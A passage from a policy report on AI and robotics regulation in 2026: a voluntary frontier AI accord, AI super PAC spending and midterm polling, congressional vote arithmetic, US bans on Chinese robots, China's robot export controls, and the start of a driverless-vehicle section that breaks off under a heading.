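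Supervision falls mainly to the companies. Business Standard notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and prescribes no common test method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Until those standards are set, each company can choose its own auditor, and the results may not be comparable. The passages quoted in The Tribune give no official or agency a supervisory role and include no promise by the companies to publish their auditors' findings.

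Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but objects that it leaves the government's role open. The FTC could use the ban on deceptive business practices to enforce the companies' public promises, for example against a company that advertised an independent audit and then skipped it. This would give the accord some legal force, but only if the FTC chose to bring a case against one of the president's co-signatories.

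The quoted passages do not mention robots, vehicles or any other physical machines. The promise about "technical systems" comes closest. In the earlier example of a warehouse that connects a general-purpose model to its robotic arms, the developer would break this promise if the model broke into the building's door controls without instructions. It probably would not break the promise if the model crushed a worker's hand while operating the arms, because the warehouse had connected the arms on purpose. The words "areas like" allow a developer to monitor physical hazards too, but do not require it to.

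Google and Nvidia both make models for robots, and the accord presumably applies to any that count as frontier models. It does not bind the many robot makers that didn't sign it. Musk, for example, signed for xAI but not for Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot.

### The president's reasons and the critics' reply

Trump had explained his opposition to binding rules before the summer's disclosures. His executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation" with burdensome regulation. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that he had cancelled a version with stricter requirements more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The signed order acknowledges that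 advanced AI raises new national security concerns and calls for the government to work closely with the industry to address them.

A voluntary accord has advantages. It can take effect at once, and the companies can revise their standards as models change, whereas Congress might need years to amend a statute. The companies also now know more about their models than any regulator does.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, thinks voluntary cooperation is not enough. The law firm King & Spalding quotes his response to the June order: "I would go farther." He wants Congress to pass his bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, which would make reporting and monitoring compulsory and set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. He said this months before the accord, but his objection applies equally to it.

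Nick Penniman, the founder of the political reform group Issue One, is more suspicious of the companies. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes a *Newsweek* online discussion on 10 November at which he summed up the industry's message as a request to be regulated, but not too much. He wants product-liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before their release. Liability works mainly by making someone pay after harm has occurred, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told the same audience that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for an existential risk (one that threatens humanity's survival).

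The dispute is mainly about what happens when safety measures hurt a company's business. A company can easily keep a promise to audit its model if the audit costs little, but this becomes harder if the audit delays a release by two months and a competitor is about to launch. A law could impose the same delay on every American company, so none would gain an advantage over another. It would not delay Chinese competitors, however, and Trump's objection to regulation is largely about them. That objection would be weaker if China accepted similar limits, so even an opponent of domestic regulation might want an international agreement.

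The pressure of 2026 moved the president slightly toward regulation. In June he had rejected stricter requirements, but in September he signed a statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The statement does not set a date or commit him to any bill. The FRONTIER Act, which would make outside audits compulsory for the largest developers, was already before Congress, but the passages of the statement that The Tribune quotes do not endorse it.

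### What the campaign money bought

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in the midterm elections of 3 November. A super PAC is a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on an election if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, supports light federal regulation that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Brockman of OpenAI is another of its largest donors.

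Its rival, Public First, wants stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei of Anthropic gave Public First $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Brockman and Amodei signed the same accord while financing opposite sides of the argument about regulation.

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to a syndicated report on NDTV Profit. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 won, and news organisations had not called two of the races when the report appeared. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of its 17 congressional candidates won. The winners included Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote state AI laws in California and Colorado, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican.

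The two networks' figures add up to $117 million, but Stan cites a lower count from a tracker, Tech Influence Watch, which found $79 million of AI super PAC spending across 68 House and Senate seats. Spending on state elections may explain part of the gap. For example, Leading the Future spent over $2 million on the race for governor of Florida.

On these figures, Leading the Future won at least 85% of its races and Public First 59%. Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would almost certainly have won without its help, so its higher win rate does not show that it had more influence on the results.

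A hypothetical example shows how large the distortion can be. One fund backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, and its money has no effect. It can still expect about 43 winners (39.2 from the safe seats plus 4 from the others), or 90% of its candidates. Another fund backs 17 candidates and raises each one's chance of winning from 50% to 60%. It can expect about ten winners, or 60%. The second fund has the lower success rate, but its money has added an expected 1.7 seats, while the first fund's has added none.

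Shortly before election day, Sledge examined federal spending records and independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The two networks had put $50.7 million into the primaries, where parties choose their candidates. In a district that always elects the same party, the primary is often the only real contest, so money is more likely to affect the outcome then than in November.

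Of this, $21.3 million went to one primary, in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, sought the Democratic nomination for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Bores lost, although Public First spent about $15 million for him and Leading the Future about $8 million against him. His defeat was a warning to other legislators who might write an AI law, but it did not send an opponent of regulation to Congress, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

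Leading the Future also lost the competitive November race on which it spent the most. It backed Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, with more than $4.1 million according to NDTV Profit, or $4.8 million according to Stan. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although the state is heavily Republican.

Donors may have good reason to support a candidate who is certain to win, because the gift may get them a hearing when a committee later drafts a bill. Those who oppose regulation need only delay or weaken the bill. But the candidates they support may still disagree with them. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future supported in Florida, won and then endorsed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails" on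 AI.

Alex Jacquez of the Groundwork Collective, a progressive advocacy group, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than the industry's money. The losses in New York and South Carolina could support either view. The New York loss suggests that writing AI rules can hurt a candidate, and the South Carolina loss suggests that accepting the industry's support can.

### What voters said about AI

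In the NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites the combined figure, 56%. NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds of voters in the same poll expected AI to do society more harm than good.

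Other polls seem to contradict this. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which less than 1% of voters considered AI and data centres the most important issue in their vote for Congress. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told the *Newsweek* audience that AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote, at 1%.

Both sets of results can be right, because a voter can call five issues "major" but name only one as the most important. In several of NBC's own exit polls, AI ranked behind every other issue on the list, including the cost of living and corruption. Most voters apparently cared about AI, but very few chose a candidate mainly because of it.

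The 56% figure also does not show how many votes AI changed. Some people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have called data centres important because their candidate talked about them. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* describes an exit poll in which most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area, yet they voted mainly for Republican candidates.

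The best evidence for an effect on votes is an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported by the researchers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The association persisted after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, so partisanship alone is unlikely to explain it. But the survey measured intentions at one moment, and something else, such as anger about rising prices, could have produced both the opposition and the support for Democrats.

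The 56% and two-thirds figures are weak evidence of how people feel about robots. NBC's question about votes combined AI with data centres, which many people dislike for reasons unrelated to what AI models do. When the August survey asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. A voter worried about the local water supply might object strongly to a robot in a warehouse or not at all.

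Data centres also differ politically from most robots because they burden their neighbours, who can organise, attend council meetings and vote on a specific site. According to Mills, opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests on data centres in November. The Cato Institute counts 21 of the successful restrictions in Ohio alone, so the result is less national than it sounds. Mancur Olson's theory would predict such a backlash, and it suggests that resistance to robots will come first from people who share a workplace with them. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard young union members in Michigan express fears about AI and jobs. He admitted that policymakers do not yet have a robust answer for them.

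Trump did not change his position on data centres. Before the election he said that Americans who wanted to live in "squalor" should do without them, and days afterwards he threatened to penalise American companies that build them overseas. The threat shows that a government opposed to safety rules may still restrict companies to help domestic industry.

### The arithmetic of the new Congress

The Democrats won both houses of the 120th Congress, which sits from January 2027 to January 2029. By the count that Lau and colleagues gave on 1 December, they hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. The Senate figure includes independents who vote with the Democrats, such as Bernie Sanders. If all members vote and every Democrat votes the same way, the party falls short of each higher threshold by the following numbers:

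| Action | Votes needed | Democrats | Votes missing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End a filibuster (prolonged debate that blocks a vote) in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |
| Consent to a treaty in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

The House count leaves three seats unassigned. If the Democrats won all three, they would still need 28 Republicans to override a veto.

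It may be possible to win over four Republican senators. Hawley already wants compulsory monitoring, and a bill on cybersecurity or children's safety might attract others. On 9 November the outgoing Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on construction permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs that data centres create. The vote was only procedural, and the bill offers something to both supporters and opponents of new construction, but it shows that large cross-party majorities are possible on matters close to AI.

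A veto would be much harder to overcome. At the current count, 18% of House Republicans and 25% of Republican senators would have to openly defy their own party's president to override one. Because an override must pass both houses, Trump needs only 34 senators to block it, so he could lose ten of his party's 44 and still succeed.

Democrats may not vote together either. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future supported with nearly $600,000, said he had concerns about AI but stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". A bill needs one more Republican vote for each Democrat who votes against it.

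This makes the states more important for physical AI, since a governor can sign a rule on warehouse robots without the president's approval. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of the government in six more states.

### Why a treaty also needs the president

A treaty would need the president's support as well as the 11 missing Senate votes. His officials negotiate the text, he decides whether to send it to the Senate, and he can decline to ratify it even after the Senate consents.

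If Trump refuses to negotiate on AI-controlled robots, senators can still pass a resolution urging him to negotiate. Committees can hold hearings on what an agreement might contain and draft the domestic laws it would require.

Trump's position matters even more because his term ends on 20 January 2029, about two weeks after the 120th Congress does. Unless he leaves office early, the new Democratic majorities will have to work with him for that entire Congress. In Robert Putnam's two-level game, the election may have widened the range of agreements that the legislature would accept, but Trump is still the chief negotiator.

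The September accord suggests what this negotiator will sign. It has no legal force, relies on the participants to check themselves, and postpones the question of binding rules. An international declaration could have the same features, and the administration has already agreed to a dialogue on AI with China. Under a treaty with inspections, he would have to accept the kind of obligation that he refuses to impose at home.

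### What the incoming committee chairs have promised

A simple majority gives the Democrats control of the committees, which can hold hearings and issue subpoenas (legally enforceable demands for documents or testimony) without the president's consent. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, joked on election day that Congress would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas. In statements collected by Tech Policy Press, lawmakers, including incoming chairs, promise scrutiny of AI companies, data centres, surveillance and the White House's ties to the industry. Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, has promised an investigation of the administration and Nvidia's leadership over the handling of chip exports.

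Some of the likely chairs have also published plans for laws, and Crowell & Moring describes two of them. Mark Warner, who may lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, proposes a process under the National Institute of Standards and Technology for testing and verifying AI models. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants developers to promptly report serious incidents, including the loss of control over an autonomous agent. Her plan would be useful for physical AI if developers had to report such incidents when the agent was operating a machine. A report might then reveal a problem before it injured anyone.

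Other Democrats have gone further. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would pause advanced AI development until Congress created a federal safety agency. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to enter secured "digital or physical systems" without authorisation. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push a bill that would require certain companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. Both proposals could affect a model that controls robots, but they are based on the model's abilities and set no conditions for connecting it to a machine.

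Congress has not decided which committee would take the lead. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee of both houses, an idea backed by Chris Van Hollen, whom he defeated in the leadership vote on 1 December. The choice of committee matters particularly for robots, because a machine that works in a factory, drives on a road and serves in an army falls under several committees.

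## Humanoid robots: Chinese industrial policy and American restrictions

Congress could not agree on rules for AI models in 2026, but members of both parties supported restrictions on Chinese robots. The Trump administration went further than most of their bills in July, when it barred new foreign-made mobile robots from the American market unless the Pentagon approves them. In November China announced controls on its robot exports. Both measures apply to trade, and neither sets conditions for the AI model that controls a robot.

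### The market and its parts

Chinese companies made 97% of the humanoid robots shipped in the first three quarters of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* (2026), which does not name the source of the count. In July, Michael Robbins told a House subcommittee that Chinese firms had "roughly 90 percent of global humanoid shipments", according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). Robbins runs the Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), a trade group that campaigns for federal support of American robotics, so he has an interest in raising alarm about Chinese dominance.

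An estimate by the research firm Omdia makes his claim plausible. Omdia estimated that about 13,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025, including more than 5,000 from AgiBot, about 4,200 from Unitree and about 1,000 from UBTech. These three Chinese companies had roughly 80% of the market, before counting any smaller Chinese makers. Such estimates depend on whether the analyst includes machines with a human-like upper body on wheels.

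This is a large share of a small market. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, most of them arms and other non-humanoid machines. The Straits Times reports that factories do not yet use humanoids at scale, and that Unitree and other Chinese firms have sold thousands of them to universities and other robot makers for research. The 97% share therefore mainly reflects sales for research, and is weak evidence of whose robots will eventually be put to work.

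American makers also depend on Chinese parts, especially actuators. Morgan Stanley estimated that a set for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from Chinese suppliers in 2025 and an average of $58,000 elsewhere, according to UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026). Avoiding Chinese suppliers would almost triple the supply-chain cost of Tesla's humanoid, Optimus Gen 2, by the bank's estimate.

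24tv.ua's *Китай вводить нові експортні правила, які вплинуть на технологічну галузь США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of American reporting, reports that Silicon Valley start-ups often bring Chinese parts home in suitcases. Sayan Mitra, a robotics professor at the University of Illinois, thinks replacing Chinese humanoids with American ones could cost ten times as much.

The United States also depends on other countries, including for industrial robots. Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month* (2026) describes it as the world's third-largest user of industrial robots and says that it imports most of its basic ones. Its strengths are in research and in some of the most advanced AI systems for robots. A limit on the number of humanoids would therefore hurt China more than the United States, and a limit on the most capable models would do the reverse.

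### Industrial policy in East Asia

China's government began to plan for humanoids before there was much of a market. In its *Guiding Opinions on the Innovative Development of Humanoid Robots* (2023), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology aimed for mass production by 2025 and a secure supply chain by 2027. It divided the technical work into the robot's "brain" (the AI that interprets its surroundings and plans), its "cerebellum" (the control of movement) and its limbs. In March 2025 the premier's annual report to the legislature named "embodied AI", the usual Chinese term for physical AI, as an industry of the future. The Communist Party's leadership then included embodied AI in its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan.

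Local officials treat a mention in a national plan as guidance on what to fund, though the mention itself provides no money. Beijing's city government set up a robotics fund of 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in 2023. In March 2025, national planners announced a venture fund that aims to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan for AI and other technologies over 20 years. Robots would receive only part of that money.

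The Straits Times attributes the many new Chinese robot firms to this policy push and to the country's deep supply chain. But in November 2025 the planners warned of a bubble, counting more than 150 makers of humanoids, many with similar products.

China's safety rules for humanoids have been weaker than its support for producing them. In 2024 five industry bodies in Shanghai published voluntary guidelines under which humanoids should not threaten human security and makers should prepare for emergencies. In late 2025 the industry ministry created a committee to write technical standards for humanoids, with the founder of Unitree and a co-founder of AgiBot among its deputy chairs. Both know the machines well, but they also have an interest in standards that their own products can meet.

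None of these documents limits which models may control a robot. Since August 2023, China has regulated generative AI services offered to the public under interim measures, but these concern text, images, audio, video and similar content. They could apply to what a household robot says to its owner, though it is much harder to see how they would apply to the motor commands that move its arm.

Japan and South Korea want robots partly because they are running short of workers. About 29% of Japan's people are 65 or older, and South Korea's share passed 20% in December 2024. South Korean manufacturers had 1,012 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees in 2023, the highest density in the world. Japan had 419, and the world average was 162.

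Japan's government subsidises robots in care homes. South Korea's industry ministry brought companies and universities together in the K-Humanoid Alliance in April 2025 to build a shared AI model for robots by 2028. Both countries also have general AI laws. Japan's, passed in 2025, contains no penalties, while South Korea's, in force since January 2026, puts duties on operators of "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and transport. Governments that promote robots in these ways would probably resist a cap on their number, but they might accept a licence that made care robots safer.

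### The bills in Congress

American legislators began with government purchases. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* describes the Humanoid ROBOT Act, which Senators Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced in November 2025. The bill would stop federal agencies and their contractors from buying robots developed by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

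In March 2026 Senators Tom Cotton, a senior Republican, and Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader, announced the American Security Robotics Act. Newsmax (2026) reports that it would bar the federal government from buying or operating ground robots made by adversaries, or spending federal money in connection with them. The armed forces and police could still study Chinese robots that had no means of exchanging data with China. The spending clause could matter a good deal to universities, which buy many Chinese robots and rely on federal grants. Elise Stefanik, a New York Republican, planned to introduce a matching bill in the House.

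John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to restrict private buyers too. His GUARD Act would have officials consider Chinese humanoids and four-legged robots for the "Covered List" of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that authorises equipment with radio transmitters. A listing would in effect ban their commercial sale, according to *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (Chen, 2026). The bill was one subject of the July hearing at which Robbins spoke.

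The House put a weaker version into the annual defence bill, which it passed in July. Section 163 would bar the Pentagon from buying, leasing or operating humanoid robots linked to China, Russia, Iran and other designated adversaries. Its fate was still undecided at the beginning of December. Huber (2026) reported in *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* that the two chambers were still negotiating the final text on 28 November, and on 1 December Lau and colleagues described continuing efforts to add restrictions on chip exports. According to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), disputes over total military spending and possible action against Iran had made it uncertain whether the whole bill would pass.

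The remaining proposal, the National Commission on Robotics Act, would create a temporary 18-member commission to advise Congress and the president, and would impose no restrictions. Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, introduced the bill in the House with a Republican and a Democratic colleague.

Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan robotics bill to develop U.S. leadership strategy* (2026) reports that senators introduced their version, S. 4686, on 4 June 2026 and that the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. The commission would study American competitiveness, foreign robotics policies, the workforce, supply chains and cooperation with industry, and deliver its final report within two years. The list does not include accidents or what AI models can do when they control a machine, although the members could presumably raise these under another heading.

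Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse. The restrictions on Chinese robots have better prospects in the next Congress than most AI bills, because Schumer, who will lead the Senate majority, sponsors one of them. They are also easier to pass than a safety licence, as Mancur Olson's theory would predict, because they would cost American robot makers little and remove some of their cheapest competitors.

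### A ban without a new statute

On 27 July, a group of national security agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a determination that foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" posed an unacceptable risk. The next day the FCC (2026) added them to the Covered List, concluding that it had no choice because a 2019 statute instructs it to list equipment after such a finding. The administration thus closed a market without waiting for Congress, using a power that Congress had already granted. The president's order against state AI laws had no comparable statute behind it.

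Allen, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices*, set out the definition. The device must:

- move or navigate on the ground
- operate at a distance from a human operator or supervisor, using commands or sensor data
- weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station
- combine a sensor that perceives the surroundings, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls functions such as movement or perception

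The software can run on the robot or elsewhere. Both humanoids and robot vacuum cleaners meet these conditions. The definition excludes surgical robots, artificial limbs, mobility aids, and certain fixed robots for industrial or medical use. It also excludes drones and driverless cars, though the FCC had already listed foreign-made drones in December 2025.

A listed robot cannot receive the FCC authorisation it needs to be sold in the United States. The ban applies only to new models, so shops may keep importing and selling models that were already authorised. It also does not restrict federal purchases, so the Pentagon could still buy a Chinese humanoid. Section 163 would close that gap.

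Unlike the GUARD Act, the listing applies to robots from every foreign country. Robbins had named Japan and South Korea among the partners that the United States needed against China, but their manufacturers now face the same ban as Unitree. A foreign maker can ask the Pentagon for a "Conditional Approval", but it must submit a plan with dates for moving production to the United States.

The FCC has also made an exception for a user, the chip maker Intel. The Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) reports that on 22 October the FCC allowed Intel to modify the driverless carts in its factories for one year. According to 24tv.ua, the carts come from Japan and South Korea.

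### How the origin test works

The FCC counts a robot as American only if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic components make up more than 65% of its total component cost.

Suppose a company assembles a humanoid in Ohio with Chinese actuators that cost $22,000 and American parts that cost $30,000. The domestic share is 30,000 divided by 52,000, or 58%, so the robot counts as foreign and needs the Pentagon's approval. If the company switched to American actuators that cost $58,000, the average price outside China, the domestic share would rise to 100%, and the total cost of components would rise from $52,000 to $88,000.

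A manufacturer could also keep the Chinese actuators and spend more on the American parts. Once those parts cost more than about $41,000, their share of the cost passes 65%. An expensive robot can therefore qualify with the same Chinese actuators that disqualify a cheaper one.

This calculation doesn't include the AI model. Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds* notes that the determination mentions "AI or machine-learning model weights", the numbers that a model learns in training. But the mention is in its description of the software that makes a machine an advanced robotic device. A freely available Chinese model such as Alibaba's Qwen adds nothing to the cost of components, so the Ohio robot with American actuators could apparently run one and still count as American. The company could also switch to a far more capable model without changing the robot's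 status.

The bills in Congress use origin in a similar way, with small exceptions. The American Security Robotics Act's research exemption depends on whether the robot can exchange data with China, not on where it was made. The FCC's exclusions depend partly on use. But none of the American measures becomes stricter as the robot's AI model becomes more capable. The inclusion of vacuum cleaners but not fixed industrial arms strong enough to kill someone suggests that injury was not the regulator's main concern.

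### China's export controls

China's rules depend more on what a machine can do. On 30 November 2026 its Commerce Ministry and customs administration announced that exporters of certain robots would need a licence from 29 December. Xinhua's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) gives the full text. Any one of the following features is enough to put a robot under control:

| Feature | Walking robot | Robot with wheeled legs |
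|---|---:|---:|
| Weight without battery | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Length of jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Height of climb | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

A robot also needs a licence if it weighs at least 80 kg with its battery and rated load, can communicate by radio or satellite, or works reliably at 55°C and above or at −30°C and below.

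An explanatory note in the announcement excludes robots with one or two legs unless they can be combined into a controlled machine, although several news organisations described the announcement as a curb on humanoids. Read literally, the note lets an ordinary two-legged humanoid leave China without a licence, whatever its weight or speed. This would fit UBTech's statement that the controls would not directly affect its business, and the view of analysts at the bank Citi, quoted in The Business Times' *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026), that the humanoid supply chain faced "no immediate impact".

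The same note weakens the controls on parts. An integrated joint (a unit that combines a motor, gears and electronics) needs a licence only if its maker designed it specifically for a controlled robot and it exceeds two thresholds for turning force. Joints designed for two-legged humanoids would therefore seem not to need one, unless Chinese officials interpret the rule more broadly. 24tv.ua nevertheless calls the restrictions on integrated joints the most alarming news for Silicon Valley.

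The controls on software and know-how pose a greater risk to humanoid makers because they apply to all types of legged robots. They cover operating systems, simulators, and systems for collecting data and training models. They also cover technology for dexterous hands, task decisions, and coordination among groups of robots.

Even here, the thresholds measure a robot's body, not its AI. The rule covers only software specifically designed for legged robots, so a general-purpose model that can also control one probably falls outside it. The announcement also restricts only exports, so a Chinese company can sell the fastest robot dog on the list to a customer in Shanghai without this licence, whatever model controls it.

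### Security or protection

Robbins told the subcommittee that a hacked robot, unlike a hacked laptop, can physically act inside a hospital, a power plant or a military base as well as expose data. He said that Chinese robots map their surroundings, record sound and send data to China, and that a software update could turn them against their owners. He also argued for a quick ban, saying that it would become more expensive with every Chinese robot an American company installs. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the full committee, compared the robots with the Chinese telecommunications equipment and drones that Congress had already restricted.

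One incident provides some evidence of the weakness that Robbins described. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that the determination cites a case in which someone gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The incident shows that the robots had poor security, but not that the Chinese government exploited it.

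A security standard for all robots would deal with that kind of flaw wherever the manufacturer was based. A restriction by country of origin makes more sense against a manufacturer that attacks its customers on its government's orders. No test at the time of sale can rule out a harmful update two years later, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work.

Chinese commentators regard the security case as a pretext. Global Times, a state-controlled newspaper, quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a Chinese technology industry alliance, who attributed the American Security Robotics Act to anxiety about China's competitiveness and predicted that it would hold back American innovation more than Chinese development. China's Foreign Ministry had made a similar complaint about a different American blacklist in December 2025, accusing the United States of overstretching the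 concept of national security.

The requirement to move production to the United States is the best evidence for this view. If spying were the only concern, a Japanese manufacturer with secure software could satisfy the Pentagon without promising to build an American factory. Cassidy also presented his bill partly as a way to keep the American lead in technology. Much of the burden falls on American researchers, who lose access to new models of cheap robots.

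But the determination also cites the danger of relying on foreign suppliers, and domestic production does reduce that danger. China's November announcement strengthened this argument by reminding American companies that Beijing can decide which robot technology leaves the country. The Commerce Ministry defended its controls in much the same terms as the Americans. According to IT之家's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), it said that the machines could be used for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, and that the controls protected national security and met China's non-proliferation obligations. Each government thus distrusts the other for using the same reasoning it uses itself. Both probably have real security concerns and also welcome the commercial advantage.

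### What the restrictions could do for an agreement

These measures have created some of the disclosure requirements that an international limit on robots would need. A foreign company that wants the Pentagon's approval must disclose every component and its country of origin, the source of the onboard software, and who is responsible for updates. Inspectors checking which models control which robots would want much of this information. They would also need to know what the model can do and whether the owner can replace it, but the disclosures Allen and colleagues describe do not include those details.

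Under China's rules, an exporter whose robot falls just short of the thresholds must write the robot's actual specifications on the customs form, and customs officers can hold the shipment if they doubt them. Over time this would give Chinese officials a record of the more capable robots that leave the country, but not of those that stay. A treaty that had to count robots could build on these records if China agreed to share them.

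The FCC's experience with electronics shows the limits of self-reporting. In October it blocked a dashboard camera and a video transmitter because they contained chips from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's own list of subsidiaries, filed with the FCC in 2023, had not mentioned HiSilicon. The FCC could still act because it can refuse a product because of its components. Software is harder to assess, since it can change a robot's behaviour a great deal without any change to the hardware. Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* reports that foreign robots already authorised may receive updates that keep them working and secure until at least January 2029.

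The power to exclude robots could also help enforce an agreement, since a manufacturer that refused inspection would lose its customers abroad. But the United States has already used most of this power, so it can no longer threaten to shut out new Chinese robots. It could still offer to readmit those that meet an agreed safety standard. American manufacturers would have good reason to lobby against such an offer, and their opposition would shrink what Robert Putnam calls the "win-set", the range of international agreements that could win approval at home.

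The greater danger is that both governments will see every limit on robots as a move in a trade dispute. China's controls, which The Straits Times called "tit-for-tat", came two weeks before a planned summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. On 28 October Trump had declared imports of foreign factory robots a threat to national security. According to 24tv.ua, the declaration's only immediate effect was to make the subject a priority for American negotiators, with the threat of new tariffs. A government that imposes a restriction as a bargaining chip can trade it away for cheaper minerals or larger soybean purchases, whatever its value for safety.

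Even if the United States sincerely proposed a cap on humanoids, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect an attempt to slow an industry that their companies dominate. American officials would have similar doubts about a Chinese proposal to restrict the most capable AI models. A single agreement covering both humanoids and AI models might spread the burden more evenly but would be harder to negotiate.

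The two governments might find it easier to agree on exports to third parties. China's Commerce Ministry has offered to discuss its controls through existing export-control talks, and both governments say they want to keep dangerous robots from people who would misuse them. They could agree, for example, not to sell certain machines to armed groups, without limiting the robots either country builds for itself.

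## Driverless vehicles: union opposition and United Nations rules

Driverless vehicles have the longest regulatory record of any form of physical AI. Unlike the trade measures on Chinese robots, the rules for these vehicles govern what the machine may do: whether it may drive without a person, where it may do so, and what evidence of safety is required. In the United States, unions and technology companies have fought for years over whether a person must stay on board, and Congress had not settled the question by early December 2026. Yet in June 2026 the United States and China both voted for common international safety rules.

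### Federal vehicles, state roads

American law regulates vehicles and drivers separately. The federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for vehicles, such as how well their brakes and airbags must work. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards. NHTSA does not approve a model before it goes on sale, though it can test vehicles afterwards and order recalls. The states license drivers, register vehicles and write the traffic laws.

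This division doesn't suit a driverless car, because its software is part of the vehicle and also does the driver's job. No federal standard measures how well the software drives. A manufacturer can certify a driverless car under the existing standards if it has an ordinary steering wheel and pedals, and each state then decides whether the car may travel with nobody behind the wheel. Most of the political conflict has therefore taken place in the states. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless trucks move from testing to commercial use.

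### Keeping a person on board

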